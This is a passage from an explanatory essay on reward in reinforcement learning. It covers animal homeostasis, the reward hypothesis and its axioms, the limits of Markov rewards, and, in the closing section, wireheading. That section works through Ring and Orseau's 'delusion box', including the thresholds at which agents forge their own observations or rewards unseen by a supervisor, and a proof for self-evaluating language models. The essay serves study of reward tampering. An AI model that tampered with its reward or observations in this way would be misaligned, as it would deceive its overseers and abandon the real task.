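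The proof complicates the debate about utility because one can describe this animal as maximising reward or as keeping its body in good condition, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the reward is accurate. The predictions differ when the animal's estimate of K is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate the effect of food from its taste and feel in the mouth, long before they digest it, and that they overeat very palatable food because the estimate is too high. Juechems and Summerfield mention older experiments in which hungry animals drank water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Like the cleaning robot that scores its own camera image, such an animal computes value for itself from information that can mislead it.

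Animals can also act on needs they do not have yet. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, each day researchers presented animals with a distinctive cue before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in 500 simulated agents that chose between warming themselves and doing nothing. The agents learned to respond to the cue because doing so kept their temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

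### Salt-deprived rats

The ethanol response took days to learn, so it could have come from a stored value that the animals revised after each injection. Rats that are short of salt revise their behaviour much faster. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge studied rats that had learned to avoid a cue for an unpleasantly salty taste. When they deprived the rats of salt, the rats sought the cue at once.

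Earlier experiments showed that sodium-depleted rats seek salt without first having to taste it in that state and discover that they like it. In the experiment that *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) analyses, the researchers finished testing the depleted rats' response to the cues before letting them taste salt in that state. In other experiments, rats had previously drunk a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. Once depleted, they sought out that liquid and drank it even when it contained no salt, although they had never tasted salt while depleted. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, takes findings of this kind as evidence that animals recompute what something is worth from their own current state.

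The homeostatic formula gives the right answer here. If sodium is the only need and a rat is at its set point, a mouthful that adds 4 units raises its drive from 0 to 4, for a reward of −4. If the rat is 6 units short, the same mouthful lowers its drive from 6 to 2, for a reward of 4. But the rat has to work this out before it takes the mouthful. An agent that knew about salt only from past rewards would have been punished every time and would have no reason to expect anything else. The rat must have something closer to the reward function itself, a rule it can apply to an outcome it has not yet experienced. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory with an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body.

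These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that an animal's values are just averages of past rewards. But they do not show that the rat wants sodium for its own sake, because an agent that wanted only the pleasure of salt would also approach the cue if it could predict when salt would be pleasant.

They also leave open whether a single signal in the brain serves as r. The usual candidate involves dopamine, a chemical messenger, and some researchers have called the neurons that release it a "reward retina". *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that how these neurons respond to the taste of salt depends on how much sodium the animal has. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main regions the neurons supply, did not change salt appetite. Inactivating the whole region did reduce the animals' motivation for salt. So the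 animals can evidently pursue salt without the dopamine signal there.

### Evolved reward functions

The set points for salt and water are presumably innate, which raises the question of what kind of reward function evolution would produce. An organism cannot directly observe how its actions affect its lifetime reproductive success, so, as Sotala notes, it cannot maximise that success directly. It needs a reward based on things it can detect.

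*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates reward from fitness. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life history. The agent never sees this score and learns from a reward function that depends on its own state. The optimal reward function is the one that gives agents the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

In their first simulation, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares divided by barriers, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops it from being hungry for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink the agent has a 10 per cent chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The locations of the food and water vary from one life to the next, so each agent has to learn them. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000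 steps. The best one differed from fitness in three of the four possible states:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The difference between the first two rows matters most because the agent is usually hungry. Reward based only on fitness must be the same in both states, whereas the best reward function penalises thirst by an extra 0.04. Many reward functions beat the best fitness-based one throughout the agent's life, and every one that beat it by the end penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agents drank far more often and did not eat enough.

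In the second simulation, the food was inside two boxes. When an agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so agents could not gain any fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that boxes were useful. An observer who did not know that food would appear later would probably say that the successful agents were playing or curious.

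The best reward differs from fitness largely because the learner is limited. Given enough time, the learning algorithm in these simulations converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so an agent with unlimited experience should discover that drinking makes eating possible. In a finite life, a reward for drinking greatly reduces how much of this the agent must learn from experience. Singh and colleagues therefore describe the optimal reward function as an adaptation both to a population of environments and to the agent's structure.

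The simulations show that a designer who cares only about fitness may do best to build an agent with a different goal. They do not show how animal rewards evolved, because the researchers chose the fitness function themselves and found the best rewards by exhaustive search. The work also poses a problem for Hibbard's argument, because its agents are still reward maximisers. If natural selection built animals this way, then animals compute their own rewards and still fit the standard theory of reinforcement learning.

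### Is the body part of the environment?

Singh and colleagues defend this position. They call the usual diagram, in which reward comes from the external world, seriously misleading for animals, a point they credit to Sutton and Barto. They instead draw an organism that contains both an "internal environment" and the agent, which is only the part that learns and makes decisions. The internal environment includes a critic that turns the animal's sensations and bodily state into reward.

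Sutton and Barto put the critic outside the agent because the reward defines the agent's task, and an agent that could change its reward at will would have no task left to perform. They therefore draw the boundary at the limit of what the agent can change arbitrarily, so an animal's muscles and hunger belong to its environment even though they are inside its body. The agent may still know exactly how the critic works, because the boundary only limits what the agent can control.

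A good answer to the claim that nature sends no rewards is to divide the animal's brain into two parts. If an animal computes the worth of food from its blood sugar, we can treat the part of the brain that computes this value as separate from the part that learns from it. The first part then sends a number to the second, as the standard theory requires, and the animal's behaviour stays the same.

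Researchers can draw the line between agent and environment in more than one place. *An Open-World Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (2020) describes a simulated world that provides no explicit reward. The simulation represents the food in the agent's stomach as a number, and the agent must generate its own positive reward when it eats and negative reward when it starves. The designers count the body as part of the environment and use "agent" to mean only the brain. Sutton and Barto would describe the same machine differently, placing the part of the brain that generates the reward outside the agent as well.

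The reply also changes the meaning of "environment". Hibbard complained that designers who rely on reward assume the environment will accurately indicate what the agent should do. An animal's internal environment does this fairly well because natural selection has shaped it for a very long time. An artificial agent has no such internal environment until somebody builds one, and building it means specifying what is good for the agent or its owners. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) quotes Sutton and Barto's description of reward as passing "from the environment to the agent", but adds that the origin of reward transcends both. For an artificial agent, reward usually originates with a person who has some purpose.

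Juechems and Summerfield object that the reply works for hunger but not for everything that affects value. A hamburger is worth less to somebody who is nervous before an exam, and less still to a committed vegetarian. They find it hard to regard moods and moral attitudes as properties of the external environment. A defender of the boundary can answer that people do not change their moral convictions at will, so convictions count as part of the environment under Sutton and Barto's test. But the vegetarian's reaction also depends on her belief that the hamburger contains meat, and a good argument might change her convictions. To produce the right reward for her, a critic would have to use what she had learned and concluded, which is supposed to belong to the agent. The boundary can still be drawn in theory, but it no longer separates two parts of a person in any useful way.

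Moving the critic across the boundary also leaves it unclear whether a rat, or a person, is pursuing the critic's output or the things that the critic evolved to detect. On Sutton and Barto's account, a rat with an electrode in its septal area is in an environment where pressing a lever produces reward, and a rat that keeps pressing has solved its task. This description is consistent, but it gives us no way to say that the rat has made a mistake or lost anything it cared about.

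### Signal or target

In the standard theory, reward does two jobs. It teaches the agent, and it is also what the agent tries to maximise. The teaching works through the difference between what the agent expected and what it got. In a common method, temporal-difference learning, the agent stores an estimate V(s) of the future reward available from each situation s. After moving to a new situation s′ and receiving reward r, it changes its estimate in proportion to

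δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where discounting is left out for simplicity. A mouse that hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets a piece of cheese, with a reward of 1, has an error of 1. It raises its estimate for the sound, which from then on predicts something good. There is good evidence that dopamine neurons signal errors of this kind. This concerns the teaching job, and it leaves open whether the mouse is aiming at r.

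Juechems and Summerfield think that people aim at goals, and that reward is a by-product. They extend the homeostatic theory from bodily needs to ambitions such as financial security or professional status. Each ambition has a set point, and reward measures how much closer the person has moved to the set points since the last step. On their account, a student who wants to become a lawyer chooses that goal first and then does what brings her nearer to it, such as studying for her exams, rather than searching through every possible future for the most rewarding one.

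To test the idea, Juechems and colleagues asked people to run virtual zoos. On each trial they chose between offers of lions and elephants, and they earned money in proportion to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Their choices depended about equally on the size of the offers and on the imbalance in the zoo. In brain scans, activity in one region of the prefrontal cortex tracked the imbalance, and activity in another tracked how far each choice corrected it.

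This is evidence that brains can represent distance from a goal. It is weaker evidence that people pursue goals instead of reward, because participants earned more by keeping the numbers even, and someone who cared only about money would have tried to do the same. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting the animals into money limits what the study can show. They also accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as eating more dessert when already full.

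They acknowledge a deeper difficulty with their theory. If reward is progress towards goals, it is circular to say that people choose goals for their reward. Set points for water may be innate, but the goal of becoming a lawyer is not. They suggest that complex goals may develop as means to simpler ones, or that people pick them up from friends and advertising, but they admit they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

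In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that both reward and expected reward leave out part of what people value. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha's conscious opinions and emotions are now secular, but when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. Somebody else might ask whether to have something spicy. The two questions divide the same menu differently and can lead to different meals, even if both people would get the same reward from every dish. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options.

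Aronowitz argues that the way people divide up possibilities helps determine which problem they are solving, and that it does not simply follow from their explicit values and beliefs. This is her answer to the objection that Masha has kept a habit and lost the value behind it. She restricts the argument to agents with limited computing power, since an ideal agent could consider every possibility in full detail. If she is right, the separation between environment model and utility function in Hibbard's formalism describes people only approximately. The example also makes introspection look less reliable, because Masha would sincerely deny having the values that Aronowitz attributes to her.

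A third view holds that all motivation has a single target, but that this target is not the reward signal. *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May 2026 (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), begins with the problems facing the alternatives. If reward consists of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury, then science and love are only ways of getting more of those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. If reward is the achievement of goals that people acquire, then we still need to explain how they acquire those goals. Learning a new goal seems to require a target that guides the learning, and on this view goals were supposed to be that target.

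He proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to estimate and maximise this quantity. He compares this to vision, where signals from the retina help a person judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, the pleasure of eating a doughnut is evidence that doughnuts are good. A person who then reads that the doughnut contains 600 calories may want it less, although no new reward signal has arrived. On this view, a reward signal that people produce in themselves is like an optical illusion, which they can learn to disregard once they know how it works.

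De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning can still work under this interpretation. Under standard assumptions, the agent's estimates converge on the truth if the signal is correct on average about the basic value of each step, but not if it is systematically misleading. His example of a misleading signal is one that responds to sugar when the agent's basic value is healthy eating.

The proposal explains why people regard compulsive behaviour as a failure, which is hard to explain if the signal itself is what they pursue. It is less clear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and he says this does not commit him to real values in the world. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness, and notes that we could explain Kurt's behaviour even if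 nothing were holy. But a drug also regulates an addict's motivation, often very strongly. To say that the drug has given the addict false evidence, we need a fact about his basic value that does not depend on what motivates him now. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value accurate as a separate question.

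## Whether a reward signal can express every goal

A defender of reward can accept that animals compute value for themselves, and even that they aim at food and not at a signal, and still argue that any agent's goal could be written as a reward that produces the same behaviour. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that this is true of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If the hypothesis is true, each of Hibbard's broader utility functions has an equivalent in rewards, and restricting utility to reward rules out no goals.

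*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the claim matters so much to the field. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. By that definition, if reward can express every goal, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

### Intelligence from a single reward

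In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defended the related hypothesis that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel trying not to go hungry, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose reward was 0 until the end of a game of Go, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter in a rich enough world. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and set up a company.

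"Reward Is Enough" distinguishes its hypothesis, that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, from the reward hypothesis, that every goal can be expressed as a reward. An agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles could become brilliant and still want nothing except pebbles, so its success would not tell us whether somebody could write a reward for what they really want. On that question, the paper says only that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and aversion to risk. A person who cannot define her goal but can recognize when it has been met can also give out the rewards herself.

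TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the article's thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it rested on repeated assertion. The criticism is partly fair, because Silver and colleagues concede that one can in principle induce any behaviour by choosing a suitable reward, so showing that an ability is consistent with some reward proves little. AlphaZero supports their stronger claim, that abilities arise without a reward designed for them, but only in board games. They also give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or social intelligence, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to economists' picture of people as calculating maximisers.

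The forum post *Reward Is Not Enough* discusses what reward a designer should give a bird that must learn to sing. The designer could give more reward for better songs, but the bird also decides how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. The same reward therefore has to improve the singing without making the bird neglect eating. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) likewise points out that accepting the hypothesis that reward is enough leaves open what the reward function should look like.

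### Turning a utility function into rewards

There is a simple argument that a suitable reward always exists. If a utility function scores each step, as the room utility did, one can send the agent that score as its reward. If it scores a whole history, as in Wyeth and Hutter's theory, the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here t is the new step and h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Suppose that the designers of the cleaning robot score its working day as follows, starting from 0:

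| Step | Utility of the history so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mops up the spill | 6 | 6 |
| Knocks over a vase | 1 | −5 |
| Sweeps up the pieces | 3 | 2 |
| Tells the supervisor about the vase | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 |

The rewards add up to the final utility because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward works the same way, with utility equal to the negative of the animal's drive.

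The sum has to be undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, these rewards are worth about 4.58 at the start of the day, while a robot that reached a utility of 4.8 on its first step and then did nothing would earn 4.8. Discounting would therefore reverse the designers' ranking of the two days, though they could correct this by dividing each reward by its discount weight.

Someone still has to specify the utility function u before the conversion can be made. To send −5 for the vase, a device must compute the utility of the history before and after the accident, so it must already contain u. It must also remember the history, since telling the supervisor about a broken vase adds 2 to utility only if the robot has broken one. Bowling and colleagues note that such a reward may be impossible to compute with limited memory. They therefore ask when a simpler Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest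 experience, is enough.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A prospect gives the probabilities of finite histories. An agent prefers one policy, or way of acting, to another if from some point onwards it always prefers the first policy's prospect to the second's. Their first four axioms, or conditions on preferences, are von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

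Completeness and transitivity, covered in the first section, mean that the agent can rank any two prospects, if only as equals, and that its rankings never form a cycle. Independence requires that mixing the same thing into two prospects in the same proportion does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The coin can have any bias, as long as it is the same in both tosses. Continuity requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

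These four guarantee a utility function over histories, and so a reward that depends on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the prospect of first experiencing step t and then A. Every step t must have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all prospects A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

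1/(1 + γ(t)) chance of t·A, otherwise B

1/(1 + γ(t)) chance of t·B, otherwise A

Let A be worth 10 and B worth 4, and let t be a wait with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.5. Then t·A is worth −1 + 5 = 4 and t·B is worth −1 + 2 = 1. The first gamble gives t·A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, for an expected utility of 4. The second gives t·B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3, which also comes to 4.

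Written in utilities, the axiom is easier to read:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) (u(A) − u(B))

The wait reduced the difference between A and B from 6 to 3. A first step can shrink the difference between two futures, or eliminate it if γ(t) is 0, but it can never reverse which one is better.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) for which

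u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

One direction of the proof takes a single line. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is defined as the utility of experiencing t alone, the previous equation becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) u(h), which is the result. Unlike in the usual theory, the discount may vary from step to step, and a discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from the preferences. For example, if experiencing t once is worth 4 and twice in a row is worth 6, the reward is 4 and the discount is 6/4 − 1 = 0.5.

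### Two rooms and a mop

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues had shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. They imagined Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent that maximises whatever reward she gives him. In one kind of task, Alice divides Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She needs a reward under which every acceptable policy is optimal and every unacceptable one earns less.

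Their most instructive example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are exactly those that take different actions in the two states. The agent could be a cleaning robot that switches between two rooms at every step, whatever it does, and either sweeps or mops the room it is in. Its owners want it to mop one room and sweep the other, so that they always have a dry floor to stand on, but they don't care which room it mops.

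Let p and q be the rewards for sweeping and mopping in the left room, and x and y the rewards for sweeping and mopping in the right. The robot starts on the left, so the rewards on the right arrive one step later.

| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Discounted reward for one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | Yes | p + γy |
| Mop | Sweep | Yes | q + γx |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | p + γx |
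| Mop | Mop | No | q + γy |

The two acceptable policies together earn p + q + γ(x + y), and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are always equal, no choice of p, q, x and y can make each acceptable policy earn more than each unacceptable one. For instance, if the owners give a reward of 1 for mopping on the left and nothing for anything else, the robot earns just as much by mopping both rooms. Later round trips multiply every row by the same factor, so they don't change which policies earn more.

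The owners' preferences break the fifth axiom. Mopping on the right is better than sweeping there if the robot has just swept on the left, and worse if it has just mopped, so changing the first action reverses the owners' ranking of the two futures. One remedy is to include the robot's last action in the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does something different from what it did in the last room. Bowling and colleagues report that a later construction by Abel and others resolves the original example in this general way.

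Another of the 2021 counterexamples is less troubling. In it, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state Bob never reaches. No reward can distinguish the two policies, but they produce the same events, so Alice does not seem to lose anything.

Tasks without a Markov reward also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also developed the reward-finding procedure that the first section credited to DeepMind, which runs efficiently if rewards may take infinitely many values.

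One of their less prominent results supports Hibbard's complaint that designers who rely on reward assume a good deal about the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will work in before she can choose a reward for the task.

### Safety, speed and risk

The two-room task needs only a little memory, but memory does not help with goals that conflict with the older axioms. Many of these goals involve several objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that an agent may maximise reward but deny that a single number is an adequate reward. They propose a vector, a list with one number for each objective.

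Adding up objectives with fixed weights can make some good compromises unreachable. Suppose one design for a delivery robot scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme designs scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. This is a problem with weighted sums in particular, because a single number can still favour the compromise if it equals the lower of the two scores. If an agent earns its speed and safety scores gradually, it would need a reward that depends on both running totals.

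A single-number reward cannot express a strict order of priority, in which no gain in speed can make up for the smallest loss of safety. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out what such a goal requires. They suppose that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe prospect. This violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of that outcome is small enough for a better result to make up for it. If a designer gives a disaster a utility of −1,000,000 and a finished job a utility of 1, the robot will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster to finish the job. A larger penalty lowers the chance the robot will accept, but not to zero. They prove that a reward of two numbers is enough when there is one such outcome. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

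Probably few people have this goal. Almost anything a robot does slightly changes the chance that somebody gets hurt, so the second number would rarely affect the choices of a robot with strict priorities. If mopping made an injury more likely by one in a billion, the robot would not mop. People who say that safety comes first usually accept risks of that size, so a large finite penalty for injuries may describe their goal better.

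Designers more often set a limit, for example by asking a taxi to go as fast as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals break independence, which requires that mixing the same thing into two plans doesn't change which is better. In a simplified version of their example, a fast journey scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a careful one scores 0 and 1. Choosing between them by coin toss averages 0.5 for speed and 0 for safety, which meets the limit. Always driving fast doesn't meet it, so the coin toss is the better plan. Now suppose that each plan applies only half the time and the taxi otherwise drives carefully. The coin toss then averages 0.25 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while the fast plan averages 0.5 and 0. Both meet the limit, so the fast plan is now better.

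One could blame the axiom for this, but the goal is odd too. The only justification for the taxi's speeding is that it would have driven carefully if chance had turned out differently. Bowling and colleagues find it much harder to reject the principle that a choice should not depend on events that never happened than to reject independence in general.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose that an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and that its score is its average total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, for a score of 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first number, and a reward based only on the latest step cannot reflect that. Bowling and colleagues suggest recording the first number in the state.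 This recovers the best behaviour, but the scoring rule still violates independence. It ranks a certain total of 1 above a certain 0, yet ranks an even chance of 1 or 0 below a certain 0, because 0.5 − 0.75 is negative. Few designers would want an agent that refuses a chance to gain something with no risk of loss.

A reward signal can more easily express a more ordinary kind of caution. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total earnings is risk-averse and still satisfies the first four axioms. Each extra pound matters less the more the agent has already earned, so its reward only needs access to the running total. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that keep such a total, which allows goals like holding it within a set range.

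*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a task with several objectives, a risk-sensitive task or a modal task. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot has a modal task if it must always be able to get back to its charger, even if it never goes back.

### Values that do not compare

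In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) consider what a designer gives up by writing a goal as a reward. They would keep the reward hypothesis, which they admit hardly deserves to be called a dogma, but they want researchers to know what its axioms exclude. They would entirely drop the other two dogmas, which are the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents and its treatment of learning as a search that can end once a solution is found.

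Their main example concerns completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. Some philosophers hold that happiness and justice are incomparable, or that a walk on the beach and a breakfast have no common measure. Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take the first if it comes with an extra £10, but someone who cannot compare them may still be undecided. A reward function has to treat the second person as either indifferent or having a preference. Because of such cases, they recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, including logical formulas and explicit constraints.

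The objection is stronger for people's values than for an agent's instructions. A robot that has to choose between two actions will do one of them, so its designer must decide how it should behave even if she cannot compare the results. She might make it ask somebody, but if she writes a reward, she has to settle the comparison in advance, and the reward will not show that she was unsure.

Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and argued about its scope. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) separates the goal that evolution serves across generations from the goals that organisms pursue within a lifetime, such as regulating temperature. It does not contest the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that the hypothesis faces independent difficulties at both levels. Abel and Ho compare reward to the syntax of a language because,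 on their account, the numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged.

### The device that sends the number

The reward hypothesis holds up fairly well. A reward that depends on the history can express any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, and if they also satisfy the fifth, the reward can depend on the latest step alone. Several goals that violate the older axioms look unattractive on inspection, though incomparable values are a serious exception. If ethical preferences include such values, Hibbard is right that rewards cannot fully express them.

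But the theorems apply equally whether the agent can compute the reward from its own observations or a designer, who may observe more than the agent does, supplies it from outside. Bowling and colleagues use the same proof for both cases.

The room utility from the first section shows how much the sender of the reward may need to know. An image of a rug looks the same whether or not there is coffee underneath, so no reward computed from only the latest image and action can match the probability that the floor is clean. To send the right number, a box on the wall would need a record of the spill and a model of the environment in which rugs do not remove coffee. Hibbard wants to put this kind of model inside the agent. A human supervisor already has one, which is a good practical reason to let her press the button, as long as she sees enough of what happens.

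The theorems also assume that the agent receives the number that the reward function assigns. They therefore cannot distinguish a robot that cares about the floor from one that cares about the number, because the two behave differently only if the robot can tamper with the box that supplies the number.

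## Agents that can alter the reward they observe

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau dropped the assumption that observations reach an agent unchanged. They considered four ideal agents modelled on AIXI, each able to rewrite its own observations, and argued that three would do so, although only one of the three has reward as its utility.

### The delusion box

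Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. For the cleaning robot, the inner environment contains the floor, the supervisor and her button. Every observation from there passes through a delusion box, a hypothetical device that runs whatever program the robot gives it. The robot's action therefore has two parts, a = (d, aᵉ). The part aᵉ acts on the inner environment, and d is the program for the box. If the inner environment sends the observation oᵉ, the robot receives

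o = d(oᵉ)

At first d passes everything on unchanged. The robot could replace d with a program that turns every button reading into a 1 and leaves the camera images alone.

The box stands for any such shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored until P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, is high enough for their argument to hold. They also assume that nothing in the inner environment can read the program, so the supervisor can't look inside the box and catch the robot.

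### When a reward-based agent uses the box

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let r̄ be the reward that the agent expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. An agent that uses the box gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. At worst it gets nothing if the box doesn't exist, so using the box is worth at least P. An agent that leaves the box alone expects r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which is worth at most

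P r̄ + (1 − P) = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

The agent will therefore use the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the cleaning robot expects a reward of 0.6 from honest work, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The threshold is 0.5 for a robot that expects 0 and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. Higher expected rewards for honest work raise the threshold, but as long as r̄ is below 1, an agent that is confident enough will use the box.

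Ring and Orseau say only that the agent uses the box no later than this. The calculation assumes the lowest possible reward for trying to use a box that isn't there and the highest possible reward for working without one. Suppose instead that the robot earns 0.6 by working, whether or not there is a box, and that a failed attempt to use one lowers this to 0.5 by wasting time. Using the box then has an expected reward of P + 0.5(1 − P), which exceeds 0.6 when P is above 0.2. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce the reward, any probability above zero is enough.

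Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard notes that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Africa and Ting (2025) give a short proof for an agent that already knows it can tamper, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They assume that one action, available in every situation, always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most some lower amount R. With discount factor γ, an agent that tampers forever earns 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. An agent that starts with an honest action earns at most R + γ/(1 − γ), even if it tampers from then on. The difference is at least 1 − R, so the best policy never includes an honest action.

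The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, makes the same point about wireheading in general. Its agents move around a grid, and one tile lets them replace every later reward with the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. They can't earn as much by collecting the grid's ordinary rewards. The uncertain part, in a real machine, is whether there is a similar way to alter the reward and whether the agent would find it.

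### Three agents without reward

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. This can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. Let k be the smallest number of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let n be the number of actions that the agent needs to reach it honestly. Using the box is worth at least P × 2^(−k), and honest work is worth at most 2^(−n). The agent therefore uses the box once

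P > 2^(k − n)

If the cleaning robot's goal is to see one image of a clean floor, the box can show it that image after one step. The longer mopping takes, the less evidence of a box the robot needs before it uses the box instead. If mopping takes four steps, the robot uses the box once P exceeds 2^(−3), or 1/8. If mopping takes ten steps, the threshold falls to 1/512.

Replacing reward with another utility function is therefore not enough to prevent tampering. The goal-seeking agent has its goal built in, but it computes success from observations that it can forge. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a designer who wants an apricot on a plate and trains an agent to obtain the percept that a real apricot would cause. The designer intended the agent to obtain that percept only by putting a real apricot on the plate, but a capable enough agent will have other ways. The same problem affects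 any goal that is a simple function of the agent's direct inputs, including the camera utility in the cleaning example.

The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau support this claim by counting mistakes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the agent's remaining hypotheses by weight, so an agent that gives the truth a weight of ρ makes roughly −log₂ ρ mistakes before learning it. If all the environments that contain a box have a combined weight of 1/1,000, the agent needs about ten mistakes to become convinced that it has a box. Learning the details of its particular environment could take thousands more, which the agent can avoid by using the box to block out that environment.

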